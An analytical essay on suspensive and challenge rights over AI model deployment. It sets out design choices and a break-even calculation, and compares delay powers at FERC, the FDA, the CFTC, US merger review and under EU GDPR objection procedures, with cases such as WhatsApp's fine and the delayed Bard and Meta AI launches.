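# Rights to delay or challenge AI deployment without a veto

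## What a right short of a veto is

Developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release, mostly choose their own launch dates. Under some arrangements, regulators, state attorneys general, outside testers or business partners can ask questions about a deployment (the step that makes a model available to users outside the company), demand reasons for it or delay it for a while, but not forbid it. Anyone with such a formal role is an overseer. Many of the checks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are limited in this way.

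On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had "paused the general release of new frontier models", as chief executive Dario Amodei put it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses, fell below the standard that more capable models need. The pause has no set end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. The six-week delay in Johnson's headline seems to apply to the training of the next model rather than the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* both connect the six weeks to that training, which Anthropic moved from November to January.

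Anthropic presented all this as its own choice. Suppose instead that it had judged the classifiers good enough and set a launch date, but an overseer disagreed.

A notice right entitles the overseer to hear of a launch before it happens. The overseer can use the time to ask for test results, brief a minister or publish a warning, but Anthropic can choose whether to listen, and the overseer has no power to delay the launch.

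A challenge right forces a review or a justification. For example, Anthropic would have to explain in writing why its classifiers suffice, or defend them before a panel. A challenge does not by itself suspend the launch.

A suspensive right stops the launch for a limited time. If the limit is thirty days, the model ships on day 31 unless Anthropic agrees to a fix, a court steps in, or the overseer obtains an extension before then.

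A veto keeps a model off the market permanently, and no other party can override it. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that government should legally be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a block would be a veto in this sense only if no court could lift it and it never lapsed.

A right to delay deployment, or suspensive right, differs from a veto in who has to act next. A developer facing a veto must persuade the overseer, however long that takes. With a suspensive right, the overseer must find a problem before the delay ends, and if it finds none, the developer can deploy without doing anything more. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) comes close to treating delay as a weaker veto when it suggests that a company's ethics board might "veto or at least delay deployment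 decisions", but the difference is bigger than "at least" implies.

The legal label can also understate a government's power. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI began with a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If Altman's description is right, the government had a say over each customer, even though the relevant executive order only called on companies to submit models voluntarily and so gave it little more than notice.

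### Eight choices behind every such right

Two suspensive rights can carry the same name and work in opposite ways. What separates them is a handful of design choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Favours release | Favours holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may use the right | A committee that management can disband | An outside body with its own legal standing |
| Trigger | Which event or finding allows its use | A serious incident that has already happened | Any release of a frontier model |
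| Threshold | How much the holder must show, or how many members must agree | Strong evidence, or a unanimous vote | Reasonable suspicion, or one member's objection |
| Clock | How long the review or hold may last | A fixed number of days from the developer's filing | A count that stops whenever the holder asks for more documents |
| Default on silence | What happens if the holder does nothing in time | The deployment proceeds | The deployment stays blocked |
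| Burden of proof | Who must convince whom | The holder must show danger | The developer must show safety |
| Renewal | Whether the holder can start another period | Never, or once on new evidence | Repeatedly, on the same evidence |
| Override | Who can end the hold early or set it aside | The developer's own directors | A court, and only on narrow grounds |

The choices interact, and the default on silence determines what happens when a board fails to act. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the majority or quorum a board needs is too high, the board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. A committee that cannot gather enough members has in effect approved the model if silence means release, but has stopped it if silence means the model stays blocked. An understaffed regulator is therefore harmless to developers under the first rule but a serious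 obstacle under the second.

The burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence, is easily confused with the threshold, which determines how much evidence is needed. A law could require the developer to show safety but accept fairly little evidence, or require the regulator to show danger but ask only for a reasonable suspicion. The burden probably matters more for frontier models than for a household appliance, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, including the model, the test logs and the incident reports. An overseer that carries the burden but has no right of access to this evidence will rarely meet even a low threshold.

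The value of a hold also depends on what happens if the developer ignores it. According to Schuett and colleagues, an ethics board inside the company has little to rely on except its relations with management, and senior management can disband it. A board outside the company can make binding decisions if both sides agree to this by contract. Even then, the worst legal consequence for the company is liability under the contract, so a developer with enough money at stake could release the model and pay. The contract might also let the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority that it did. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, whose power concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, not model releases.

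Members of a board without binding powers can still publicize their objections or resign. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The members had no right to advance notice, so they learned of the decision too late to argue about it, and their resignations more or less ended the board.

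Constitutions offer older models for delay, though they transfer badly to companies. The UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* removed most of the veto of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, which can now delay a tax or spending bill for one month and most other bills for about a year. The longer delay is at least 13 months in practice, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), and the elected House of Commons has had to push a bill through it only seven times, partly because the Lords often back down early. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, has a looser device called the Ioannina mechanism. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009), governments that muster at least 55% of what they would need to block a law can make the Council keep looking for a solution "within a reasonable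 time", which is not defined in days. Poland argued during the treaty negotiations that two years was reasonable, as DW reported, while the other governments kept the option of voting at any time, as the Robert Schuman Foundation explained. A majority of states has good reason to be patient with a minority, since an outvoted state can refuse to comply or, like the United Kingdom in 2020, leave the EU. Companies are much less free to defy a lawful hold, because they face courts and fines if they do, and they lose sales with every day they obey it.

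### When waiting pays

Those lost sales can go into a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the model is seriously unsafe, *q* the chance that a review finds and fixes the fault if there is one, and *H* the harm, in money, that the fault would otherwise cause. Let *c* be the cost of each day's delay and *T* the length of the delay in days.

Release the model at once and the expected harm is *p·H*. Hold it for review and the expected harm falls to *p·(1 − q)·H*, at a cost of *c·T*. The hold pays when the harm it averts exceeds what it costs:

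*p·q·H > c·T*

The break-even length, beyond which waiting costs more than it saves, is *p·q·H / c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2%, *q* is 50%, *H* is $10 billion and *c* is $3 million a day. The expected saving is 2% × 50% × $10 billion, or $100 million. Dividing that by $3 million a day gives a break-even delay of about 33 days. If the overseer may hold only models that an earlier test has flagged, and *p* is 10% among those models, the expected saving rises to $500 million and the break-even delay to about 167 days.

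The jump from 33 to 167 days comes entirely from the trigger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are unsafe, and a test flags 16 of them along with 144 of the 980 safe ones. One in ten of the 160 flagged models is then unsafe. Holding all 1,000 for thirty days would cost $90 billion and avert $100 billion of harm on average. Holding only the flagged 160 would cost $14.4 billion and avert $80 billion. That is much better value, but four unsafe models are released without a hold, and nine in ten holds delay developers whose models are safe.

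Nobody should use this formula to set an actual time limit. Schuett and colleagues call assessing the risks of state-of-the-art systems "extremely difficult", and any error in *p* or *H* carries over to the answer. If the guess for *H* is off by a factor of ten, 33 days becomes 3, or 333. The formula is more useful for seeing whether a design choice raises or lowers the answer, and even for that it needs some corrections.

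One is false alarms. The calculation already includes the cost of the days that safe models spend waiting, but it assumes that the review then clears every safe model. Suppose the review wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, and each mistake delays the model by another sixty days. That adds nearly $18 million to the expected cost in the 2% example and cuts the break-even from 33 days to about 27.

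The formula also treats *q* as fixed, although a longer review should find more. With the same invented *p* and *H*, each percentage point of *q* is worth $2 million. Suppose the first ten days of review bring *q* to 30%, the next ten add 16 points and the last ten add 4. Each ten-day stretch costs $30 million, but the first is worth $60 million, the second $32 million and the third only $8 million, so the overseer should stop at day 20. The full thirty days would still pass the break-even test, because they are worth $100 million and cost $90 million. The test gives the longest hold that is better than no hold, which is usually a good deal longer than the best hold.

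The costs of delay and the harm from deployment fall on different people. Delay also costs customers who would have used the model. If they lose $2 million a day on top of the developer's $3 million, the break-even drops from 33 days to 20. But a developer may expect to pay for only part of the damage its model does. If it expects to bear a tenth of *H* and all of its own $3 million a day, its private break-even is about three days. This gap is the main economic reason for giving the right to somebody other than the developer. Developers do sometimes wait, as Anthropic did when it paused, but the gap suggests that they will often stop waiting sooner than the public would like.

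A hold can also be partial, as when OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 left some partners with access. This lowers *c*. If *c* falls from $3 million to $1 million a day, the 33 days become 100, provided the limited release does not itself allow much of the harm.

### When a delay works as a ban

A hold that is temporary in law is a de facto veto if it is so long, so costly or so easy to renew that it works as a permanent block. A rough test is to compare the longest possible hold with the time a model normally stays ahead of its rivals.

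Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured the second quantity in a short analysis of how long GPT-4 led the field. It ranked models by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and counted the days between the release of each top-scoring model and the release of the model that beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

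The 30-day review window in the United States takes up about three fifths of a seven-week lead. Bills in Congress propose 45-day orders, which would take up nearly all of that lead, and 90-day orders, which would last almost twice as long as it. The length that matters is the longest hold the rules permit, including renewals. Anyone planning a launch has to allow 135 days for a 45-day order that an overseer may renew twice.

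This ratio is only a rough guide. Epoch counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the gap between two models is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The last lead was still running when the data ended. A model that has lost first place still earns money, since plenty of customers buy the second-best model because it is cheaper or because they already use it. Although a hold longer than seven weeks is therefore not automatically a de facto veto, it can last for the whole period in which the model would have been the best available, and the developer may well drop the model and move on to the next.

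The effect of a hold also depends on whether it applies to every developer, because a developer held alone falls behind its rivals. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes Amodei, who called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose that delay and could have ended it at any time. An overseer's hold of the same length would set a developer back as far, and the developer could not end it.

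Competition also limits the benefits of a long hold. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the most capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The invented example allowed 167 days for a flagged model, or about five and a half months. By then, if the average gap holds for the dangerous ability in question, a person with bad intentions could get something similar elsewhere, and *H*, the harm that holding this one model averts, would be much smaller. An overseer who wants to hold the model longer needs a different kind of reason, for example that the model itself takes actions nobody authorized, which rival models may not do.

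## Waiting periods in energy, medicines, derivatives and mergers

US agencies have had powers to delay companies' decisions since at least the 1930s, so companies have had decades to adapt to them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can suspend a new electricity rate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a clinical trial, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can delay a futures exchange's new rule. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), can delay a large merger.

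In each case, the company files its plan and a waiting period begins. If the agency does nothing before the period ends, the company may go ahead. The rules differ mainly in what happens once an agency steps in.

| Decision | Trigger | Threshold for a delay | Clock | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New electricity rate (FERC) | A utility files the rate | Written reasons | 60 days' notice, then a suspension of up to five months | The rate takes effect |
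| Clinical trial (FDA) | A company applies to test a new drug on people | A finding on a listed ground, such as unreasonable risk or missing information | 30 days before a hold, no limit after one | The trial may start, but a trial on hold stays stopped |
| New exchange rule (CFTC) | An exchange certifies the rule | The rule is novel, complex, poorly explained or possibly unlawful | 10 business days, then a stay of 90 days | The rule takes effect |
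| Large merger (FTC and DOJ) | The deal exceeds a size set by law | A request for relevant documents | 30 days, then up to 30 more once the companies comply | The companies may close the deal, but the agencies may still sue |

### Electricity rates and the refund condition

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility that wants to change a rate must give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the public 60 days' notice. FERC can then open a hearing, with or without a customer complaint, and suspend the rate while the hearing runs. It must give the utility its reasons in writing, but it does not have to show first that the rate is unlawful. At the hearing, the utility must prove that an increase is "just and reasonable".

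This threshold is low and the company bears the burden of proof, so the time limit is important. FERC can suspend the rate for no more than five months beyond the date it would otherwise have taken effect. If FERC has not decided by then, customers start paying the new rate, normally about seven months after the utility filed it.

They may get some of it back, however. FERC can order the utility to keep detailed records of the extra money it collects and who paid it. If FERC later finds part of the increase unjustified, it can make the utility refund that part with interest. Under FERC's refund rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the interest compounds quarterly and the utility pays the cost of making the refunds.

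Suppose a utility charges $50 per megawatt-hour and files for $60. FERC suspends the increase for the full five months, during which customers still pay $50. The rate then rises to $60, and a year later FERC decides that only $54 was justified. A town that buys 100,000 megawatt-hours a month has overpaid by $6 on each, or $7.2 million over the year, and gets that back with interest.

The utility also lost $2 million from this one town, because it was entitled to $4 more per megawatt-hour during the five-month suspension and section 205 does not require customers to repay the difference. A long suspension therefore costs money to a utility that is entitled to an increase, while the refund condition mostly adds bookkeeping. The Act sets a maximum length for a suspension but no minimum, so FERC can keep the suspension short and rely on the refund to protect customers.

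If FERC does not suspend the rate at all, customers lose much of that protection. In a court case involving Xcel Energy Services, FERC (2020) argued that for 70 years it had read the Act to bar suspension and refunds after a rate goes into effect. This was FERC's position as a litigant, not a ruling. On this reading, FERC can change such a rate only under section 206 of the Act, which shifts the burden of proof to FERC or the complaining customer, who must show that the rate is unjust. Refunds under section 206 cannot cover the period before the complaint, and they are limited to 15 months, with an exception for utilities that drag out the case.

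In 2018, Congress provided that if the 60 days run out because FERC's commissioners are split two against two, or because FERC has too few members to vote, the failure to act counts as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must then put a written explanation of their views on the record. The rate still takes effect, but its opponents can appeal the order and challenge the commissioners' reasoning.

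### Trials that stay stopped

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application. Under FDA rules in the eCFR, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the FDA agrees, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. For a Phase 1 trial, usually the first test in humans, the FDA can order a hold if participants would face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" or the doctors running the trial are not qualified. It can also order a hold if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk, so it does not have to show that a drug is dangerous before stopping a trial. For later phases, it can also object to a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives.

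The FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Archived FDA guidance distinguishes complete holds from partial ones. A hold can also stop an ongoing trial. The company may not then enrol new patients, and it should take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. If the FDA sends comments without a hold order, they are only advice, and the company can continue the trial.

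Once the FDA has ordered a hold, however, its silence keeps the trial stopped. The company corrects the problem and sends a complete response, which the FDA must answer within 30 days. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company still may not proceed until the FDA tells it that the hold is over. The company can ask the agency to reconsider. If all the trials in an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may propose to terminate it.

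A clinical hold can therefore become a de facto veto even if the FDA never makes a final decision against the drug. This is partly deliberate, because if a trial could start on day 31 whenever the agency was slow, trial participants would bear the consequences of the delay. Under the actual rule, the company bears them, along with any future patients who would have benefited from the drug.

### When novelty is enough for a delay

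Exchanges that trade futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat) can put most new rules into effect without approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They certify that a rule or product complies with the law, and the CFTC (2023) described this as the typical route. eCFR's *Self-certification of rules* gives the CFTC 10 business days to review a certified rule before the exchange can use it.

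Within that time the CFTC can announce a stay, which gives it another 90 days. It can do this only if the rule raises "novel or complex issues" that take more time to analyse, the exchange has explained the rule inadequately, or the rule may conflict with the law. The CFTC must invite public comments for 30 days during the stay. The rule takes effect when the 90 days end, unless the CFTC has objected that it does conflict with the law.

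The CFTC needs stronger grounds to object to a rule than to stay it. Novelty alone can justify a delay but not an objection, so if novelty is still the CFTC's only concern after 90 days, it must let the rule take effect. This is probably the most useful of the four designs to study for new AI models, because an overseer may have good reason to want more time but little proof of danger. The 90-day stay also matches the longest suspension orders that bills in Congress propose for AI.

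After an objection, the exchange can still submit a revised rule, or the same rule with better support, so even an objection is not a veto. But the exchange cannot simply recertify the original rule, because the objection is presumptive evidence that the certification would be untrue.

Delaying a rule is easier before it takes effect than afterwards. Commission staff can order the 90-day stay on the commissioners' behalf. Only the commissioners can suspend a rule already in use, and only during formal proceedings over a false certification or a change to the rule. In an emergency, an exchange can act first and file within 24 hours. A hold on AI models would probably need a similar exception to avoid delaying urgent security fixes.

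A dispute over which agency has jurisdiction can also delay a new product, regardless of how risky the product is. Some new products resemble both derivatives, which the CFTC regulates, and securities, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. If either agency asks for a ruling on jurisdiction, the certification stops until there is a final order, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023).

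### Mergers, with figures

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the FTC and the DOJ and wait 30 days. During that time, either agency can issue a "second request" for more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. Only a federal court can extend it further. To stop the merger after the wait ends, an agency must get a court injunction.

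If the agencies let the 30 days lapse, the companies can proceed with the merger, but this does not count as approval. The agencies can still sue years later, so the companies could lose what they bought.

The longer hold rarely applies. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 (9.7%) of the 1,944 transactions they could have held and issued second requests in 41 (2.1%), according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024* puts the share with second requests between 1.6% and 3.0% in each of the previous ten years.

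Merger review limits total delay in the same way as flagging in the break-even calculation. Every company waits a month, which is a small burden, and about one in forty waits much longer. That rate of 2% or 3% doesn't show how often FERC, the FDA or the CFTC uses its powers, because each has a different trigger and threshold.

The agencies can also end the first wait early on request. A&O Shearman reports that they granted 76% of these requests in fiscal year 2020 and 29% in 2025.

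Most merger disputes end without a court ruling. In fiscal year 2024, the agencies took action against 32 mergers, and only six led to litigation. The companies dropped or restructured the other 26 deals. Of the 18 actions in 2025, five led to lawsuits and five to settlements, and the companies abandoned or restructured the other eight deals before any litigation. Not all the actions came from that year's second requests. The FTC brought eight of the 18, including one over a deal that the companies had not reported under the Act.

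Mergers that get a second request seem to survive more often than they fail. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Akin, counted 16 publicly known investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Seven ended in a settlement, seven closed without one, and two ended when the companies abandoned the merger. The agencies filed no complaint to block any of the mergers. The sample is small and includes only investigations that an agency or a company disclosed.

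The outcome of a merger dispute depends as much on who is in charge as on the law. No merger dispute in 2024 ended in a settlement. After a new administration took over, with the same statutory right to delay mergers, settlements were the most common outcome Akin found in 2026.

More paperwork did not obviously help either. From February 2025 the agencies used a longer filing form, which by their own estimate raised the average preparation time from 37 hours to 105. Companies rushed to avoid it, filing 213 transactions that February and 75 in March. The shares of deals that the agencies investigated or subjected to a second request stayed close to earlier levels. A&O Shearman, whose clients have to fill in such forms, takes this as a sign that the extra information revealed few additional problems. But the data cover only part of a year, which is too little to confirm that, and the agencies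 might have used the information to investigate the same number of mergers better. A federal court in Texas later struck down the new form.

### How 60 days becomes nine months

The Act's two waiting periods add up to 60 days, but according to Akin, the average second-request investigation that ended in the first half of 2026 took 9.1 months. That was down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025, although before 2015 the average was regularly under eight. Akin appears to count from the announcement or signing of the deal, so its figures include some time before the companies filed. It stops counting when the agency decides whether to challenge the merger, so the figures exclude the time a lawsuit adds. Nine months is more than five times the median time a top AI model has kept its lead.

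Part of the extra time comes from the gap between the two waiting periods. The second 30 days begin only when the companies have handed over what the agency asked for, and there is no limit on how long that may take. In an example from the merger rules in the eCFR, which involves two unusually quick companies, the agency sends its requests on day 26, the companies answer on days 35 and 44, and the wait ends on day 74. A company can ask a senior official who is not responsible for the case to decide whether a request is unduly burdensome, but the agency still largely determines how much work the companies have to do.

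Merging companies also sign timing agreements, in which they promise the agency not to close the merger until some date after the statutory wait ends. The National Law Review describes an FTC model under which companies would wait 60 days after complying in simpler cases, 90 days in complex ones and possibly more in especially complicated industries. They would also have to give the FTC 30 days' notice before saying they had complied, and another 30 before closing.

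The DOJ's model agreement (2026) sets the earliest closing date at 60 days after compliance. The previous version set it at 90 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review*. In return, companies can hand over the most important documents first, and the DOJ will tell them within 35 days whether it will drop the case, narrow its request or require everything it asked for. But the 35 days start only when both companies have certified that first batch, and the agreement sets no deadline for finishing the batch. Fortes and May (2026) noted in *US DOJ offers phased second-request review in exchange for timing agreement* that companies can get this early review only by accepting a 60-day wait instead of the 30 days set by the Act.

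The FTC states that a timing agreement does not change when the statutory waiting period expires. Any further delay is contractual, and companies could refuse to agree to it. They probably sign because an agency that has run out of time may sue to be safe, but with another month it might be persuaded or accept a settlement. A contract can also cover events that the statute leaves out. Under the Act, a deadline moves only if it falls on a weekend or public holiday, but the model timing agreement from the FTC (2019) adds a day for every day that a government shutdown closes the agency.

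If the first 30 days are nearly over and the agency still has questions, the buyer can also start a new 30-day wait, without paying another fee, by withdrawing its filing and resubmitting it within two business days. It can do this only once, and only before it receives a second request. The extra month is worthwhile if it helps the buyer avoid a nine-month investigation.

Anyone who can declare a file incomplete has some control over when the clock starts, however many days the law sets. If a merger filing does not comply with the rules, the agency tells the company what is missing, and the 30 days run from the date a proper filing arrives. The FDA has 30 days to answer a company on hold, starting only when the agency has the company's complete response.

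Under the CFTC's rules, the 10-business-day review period restarts if an exchange makes a substantive change to its filing, unless the CFTC asked for the change. This is a sensible limit because it stops the agency from repeatedly extending its own deadline by requesting changes, and stops an exchange from filing a vague draft and submitting the real rule on day nine without restarting the review. An AI law would need similar limits on both the overseer and the developer, because a developer may still be changing its model, safeguards or test results during the review.

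### Why a model is harder to reverse than a price

FERC can let a disputed rate take effect because the harm is an overpayment, which a refund with interest more or less undoes. The utility knows who paid and how much, and it will normally still be in business to repay them.

Mergers are harder to undo. Before 1976, according to the FTC's 2024 report, companies often completed mergers before the agencies had examined them properly. Long court cases followed, and where no effective remedy was practicable, the harm to consumers "continued indefinitely". Harm from a drug trial can be even harder to reverse, since nobody can take back a dose that has injured a patient. The four holds are roughly stronger where the harm is harder to undo, from a rate that takes effect subject to refund to a trial that stays stopped until the FDA agrees. The match is not exact, because a merger can go ahead by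 default even though it may be very hard to reverse.

How far a developer can reverse the release of an AI model depends first on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off or return to an older version, perhaps within hours. That prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done with it, such as stealing data or writing malicious software. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, even if the developer is ordered to withdraw it.

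Refunds would also often reach the wrong people. A utility's customers are the ones who overpay, but the victims of a misused model may never have been the developer's customers. Returning a hacker's subscription fee would not help a hospital whose records the hacker stole. The amount owed is also harder to calculate, because FERC compares two prices, while a court would have to decide how much of the theft the hacker could have carried out without the model. In the worst cases, the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

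Some of FERC's method could still apply to AI. An overseer could let a model launch on condition that the developer keeps usage logs, has the previous version ready to restore and sets money aside for claims. If money could fully repair half of the $10 billion harm in the earlier break-even example, the longest hold worth its cost would fall from 33 days to about 17. For the other half, the overseer would have to limit how many people are exposed while it is still learning about the model. Early drug trials start with a small group of participants, and a developer can similarly give access to a few customers first.

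## Objections between European data protection authorities

European privacy law lets regulators delay each other as well as companies. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), every member state has its own data protection authority, but a company that operates across borders deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main European establishment. Google, Meta and X all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority. The authorities of other affected countries may object to its draft decisions.

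The GDPR matters to AI developers because they train models on personal data, such as social media posts, and their chatbots process whatever users type. A developer does not normally need an authority's approval before a launch, but an authority can demand information, warn the developer about its plans or impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The only reason a definitive ban is not a veto is that a court can overturn it.

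### From draft to binding decision

The lead authority investigates and sends the other authorities a draft decision. The GDPR requires it to do so "without delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The others then have four weeks to object. If none does, all the authorities, including the lead, are treated as agreeing with the draft and are bound by it.

If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of the national authorities. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it has not decided by then, it has two more weeks and needs only a simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. The lead authority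 must then issue a final decision in line with the Board's within another month.

A minority of just over a third of the Board can block a decision for at most two months, after which the voting threshold drops from two-thirds to a bare majority. This prevents the kind of deadlock in which a two-two split at FERC lets an electricity rate take effect.

While the Board considers an objection, the authorities involved may not decide the disputed matter, and the company can normally carry on as before. If the draft decision would ban a product, an objection to another part of it also delays the ban. Stopping the product in the meantime requires a separate order.

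### What an objection must show

Under Article 4(24) of the GDPR, an objection must be "relevant and reasoned". It must dispute either whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed response complies with it, and must clearly demonstrate how significant the draft decision's risks are for people's rights. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 09/2020 on relevant and reasoned objection under Regulation 2016/679* (2021) explain how to meet this test.

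An objection is relevant only if following it would change the conclusion. General worries about a company and disagreements over wording do not count. To be reasoned, the objection must identify the factual or legal mistakes in the draft and explain why correcting them would lead to a different result. The objector must supply its facts and arguments within the four weeks, ideally in one submission, and the Board recommends that it also propose new wording.

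The objector must also show that adopting the draft unchanged would pose "substantial and plausible" risks, which are distinct from the risks of the product. Suppose the DPC proposed only a reprimand for a developer that had trained a model on people's posts about their illnesses. The French authority would have to say which part of the draft was wrong, why the law required a different measure, such as an order to stop, and what would happen to people if the developer received only a reprimand. Objecting that the model was dangerous would not be enough. The people at risk can include those whose data the company might process in future.

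This is much more than FERC needs to suspend a rate, though the Board is somewhat more lenient with an objector that the lead authority has not kept informed. An authority can object that an investigation missed something important, or that a fine is too low. In one of the Board's examples, a company accidentally publishes the names and phone numbers of 100,000 clients for two days, and the lead authority plans a reprimand. Another authority can object that the scale of the leak calls for a fine.

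### WhatsApp's fine, before and after

The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) inquiry into WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta (then called Facebook), shows how far objections can change an outcome. According to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the DPC opened the inquiry in December 2018 to examine whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The DPC circulated a draft decision two years later, and eight other authorities objected.

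The draft proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). WhatsApp had already set aside €77.5 million, as BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute* reported. The objectors disputed which rules WhatsApp had broken, whether certain data counted as personal and whether the penalties were adequate, according to Cyprus Mail's *Is WhatsApp compliant with privacy laws* (2021).

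The DPC could not agree with the objecting authorities and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. The Board decided on 28 July, within its two-month deadline. It found further infringements and instructed the DPC to reassess and increase the fine. On 2 September the DPC announced a fine of €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes €90 million of the fine to one of the added findings, a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency. The DPC also ordered WhatsApp to bring its practices into line with the law.

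The case took nearly 33 months, about 24 of them before the draft, and it is still not over. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but the court refused to hear the case because it thought WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in a national court. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed this refusal in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It found that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly because that decision left the DPC no discretion over the matters it settled. The General Court must now decide the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the rules at all. The ruling gives companies another way to contest the result of an objection, but it does not suspend anything by itself.

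### Three months of acting alone

Article 66 gives an authority that cannot wait for the lead authority a suspensive right in the strict sense. In exceptional circumstances, if the authority sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can immediately impose a provisional measure that applies only on its own territory and lasts up to three months.

To secure a lasting measure, the authority can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also ask for one when the lead authority has failed to act. If an authority asks another for help and gets no response within a month, the law presumes urgency, so the authority does not have to prove it.

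From April 2027, a national authority will have to send the Board its request at least four weeks before the provisional measure expires. That leaves it about two months to build a case that might take a lead authority years. After receiving the request, the Board's chair has a week to register it. If the chair and the Board both use all their time, the authority that must adopt the final measure has about a week left.

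### Bard, Meta AI and Grok

Regulators delayed three prominent AI projects in Europe between 2023 and 2025 without completing any of these procedures.

The first was Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. In June 2023, Google told the DPC that it intended to launch Bard in the EU that week. The DPC said publicly that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. It issued no order, but Google postponed the launch until 13 July. By then Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and had agreed to report to the DPC after three months of operation. Bard had been available in the US and UK since March, so the DPC's objection can explain at most the last month or so of the EU's wait.

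Meta told European users that from 26 June 2024 it would train its AI models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent but lets people object. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked the authorities there to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. On 14 June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that Meta had paused the plan after talks with the regulator. Meta said the DPC had asked for the delay on behalf of the European authorities, and that the company could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being.

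In September 2024, the DPC used a different power and asked the Board how the GDPR applied to AI models. Any authority can request an opinion on a general question, and the Board must give it within eight weeks, or 14 if the subject is complex. The Board replied in December. It accepted that legitimate interest could justify training, but only if the developer needed the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights did not outweigh the developer's interest. It also warned that unlawful training could make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model no longer contained personal data. The Board did not decide whether Meta's plan was lawful, so the DPC still had to apply the opinion to that plan.

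Meta launched its assistant in Europe in March 2025 without training it on European users' data, and announced in April that it would go ahead with that training. According to the DPC, Meta had by then made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, given people more time to object, and added measures to remove identifying details from the training data. The DPC also required a report on whether these safeguards worked.

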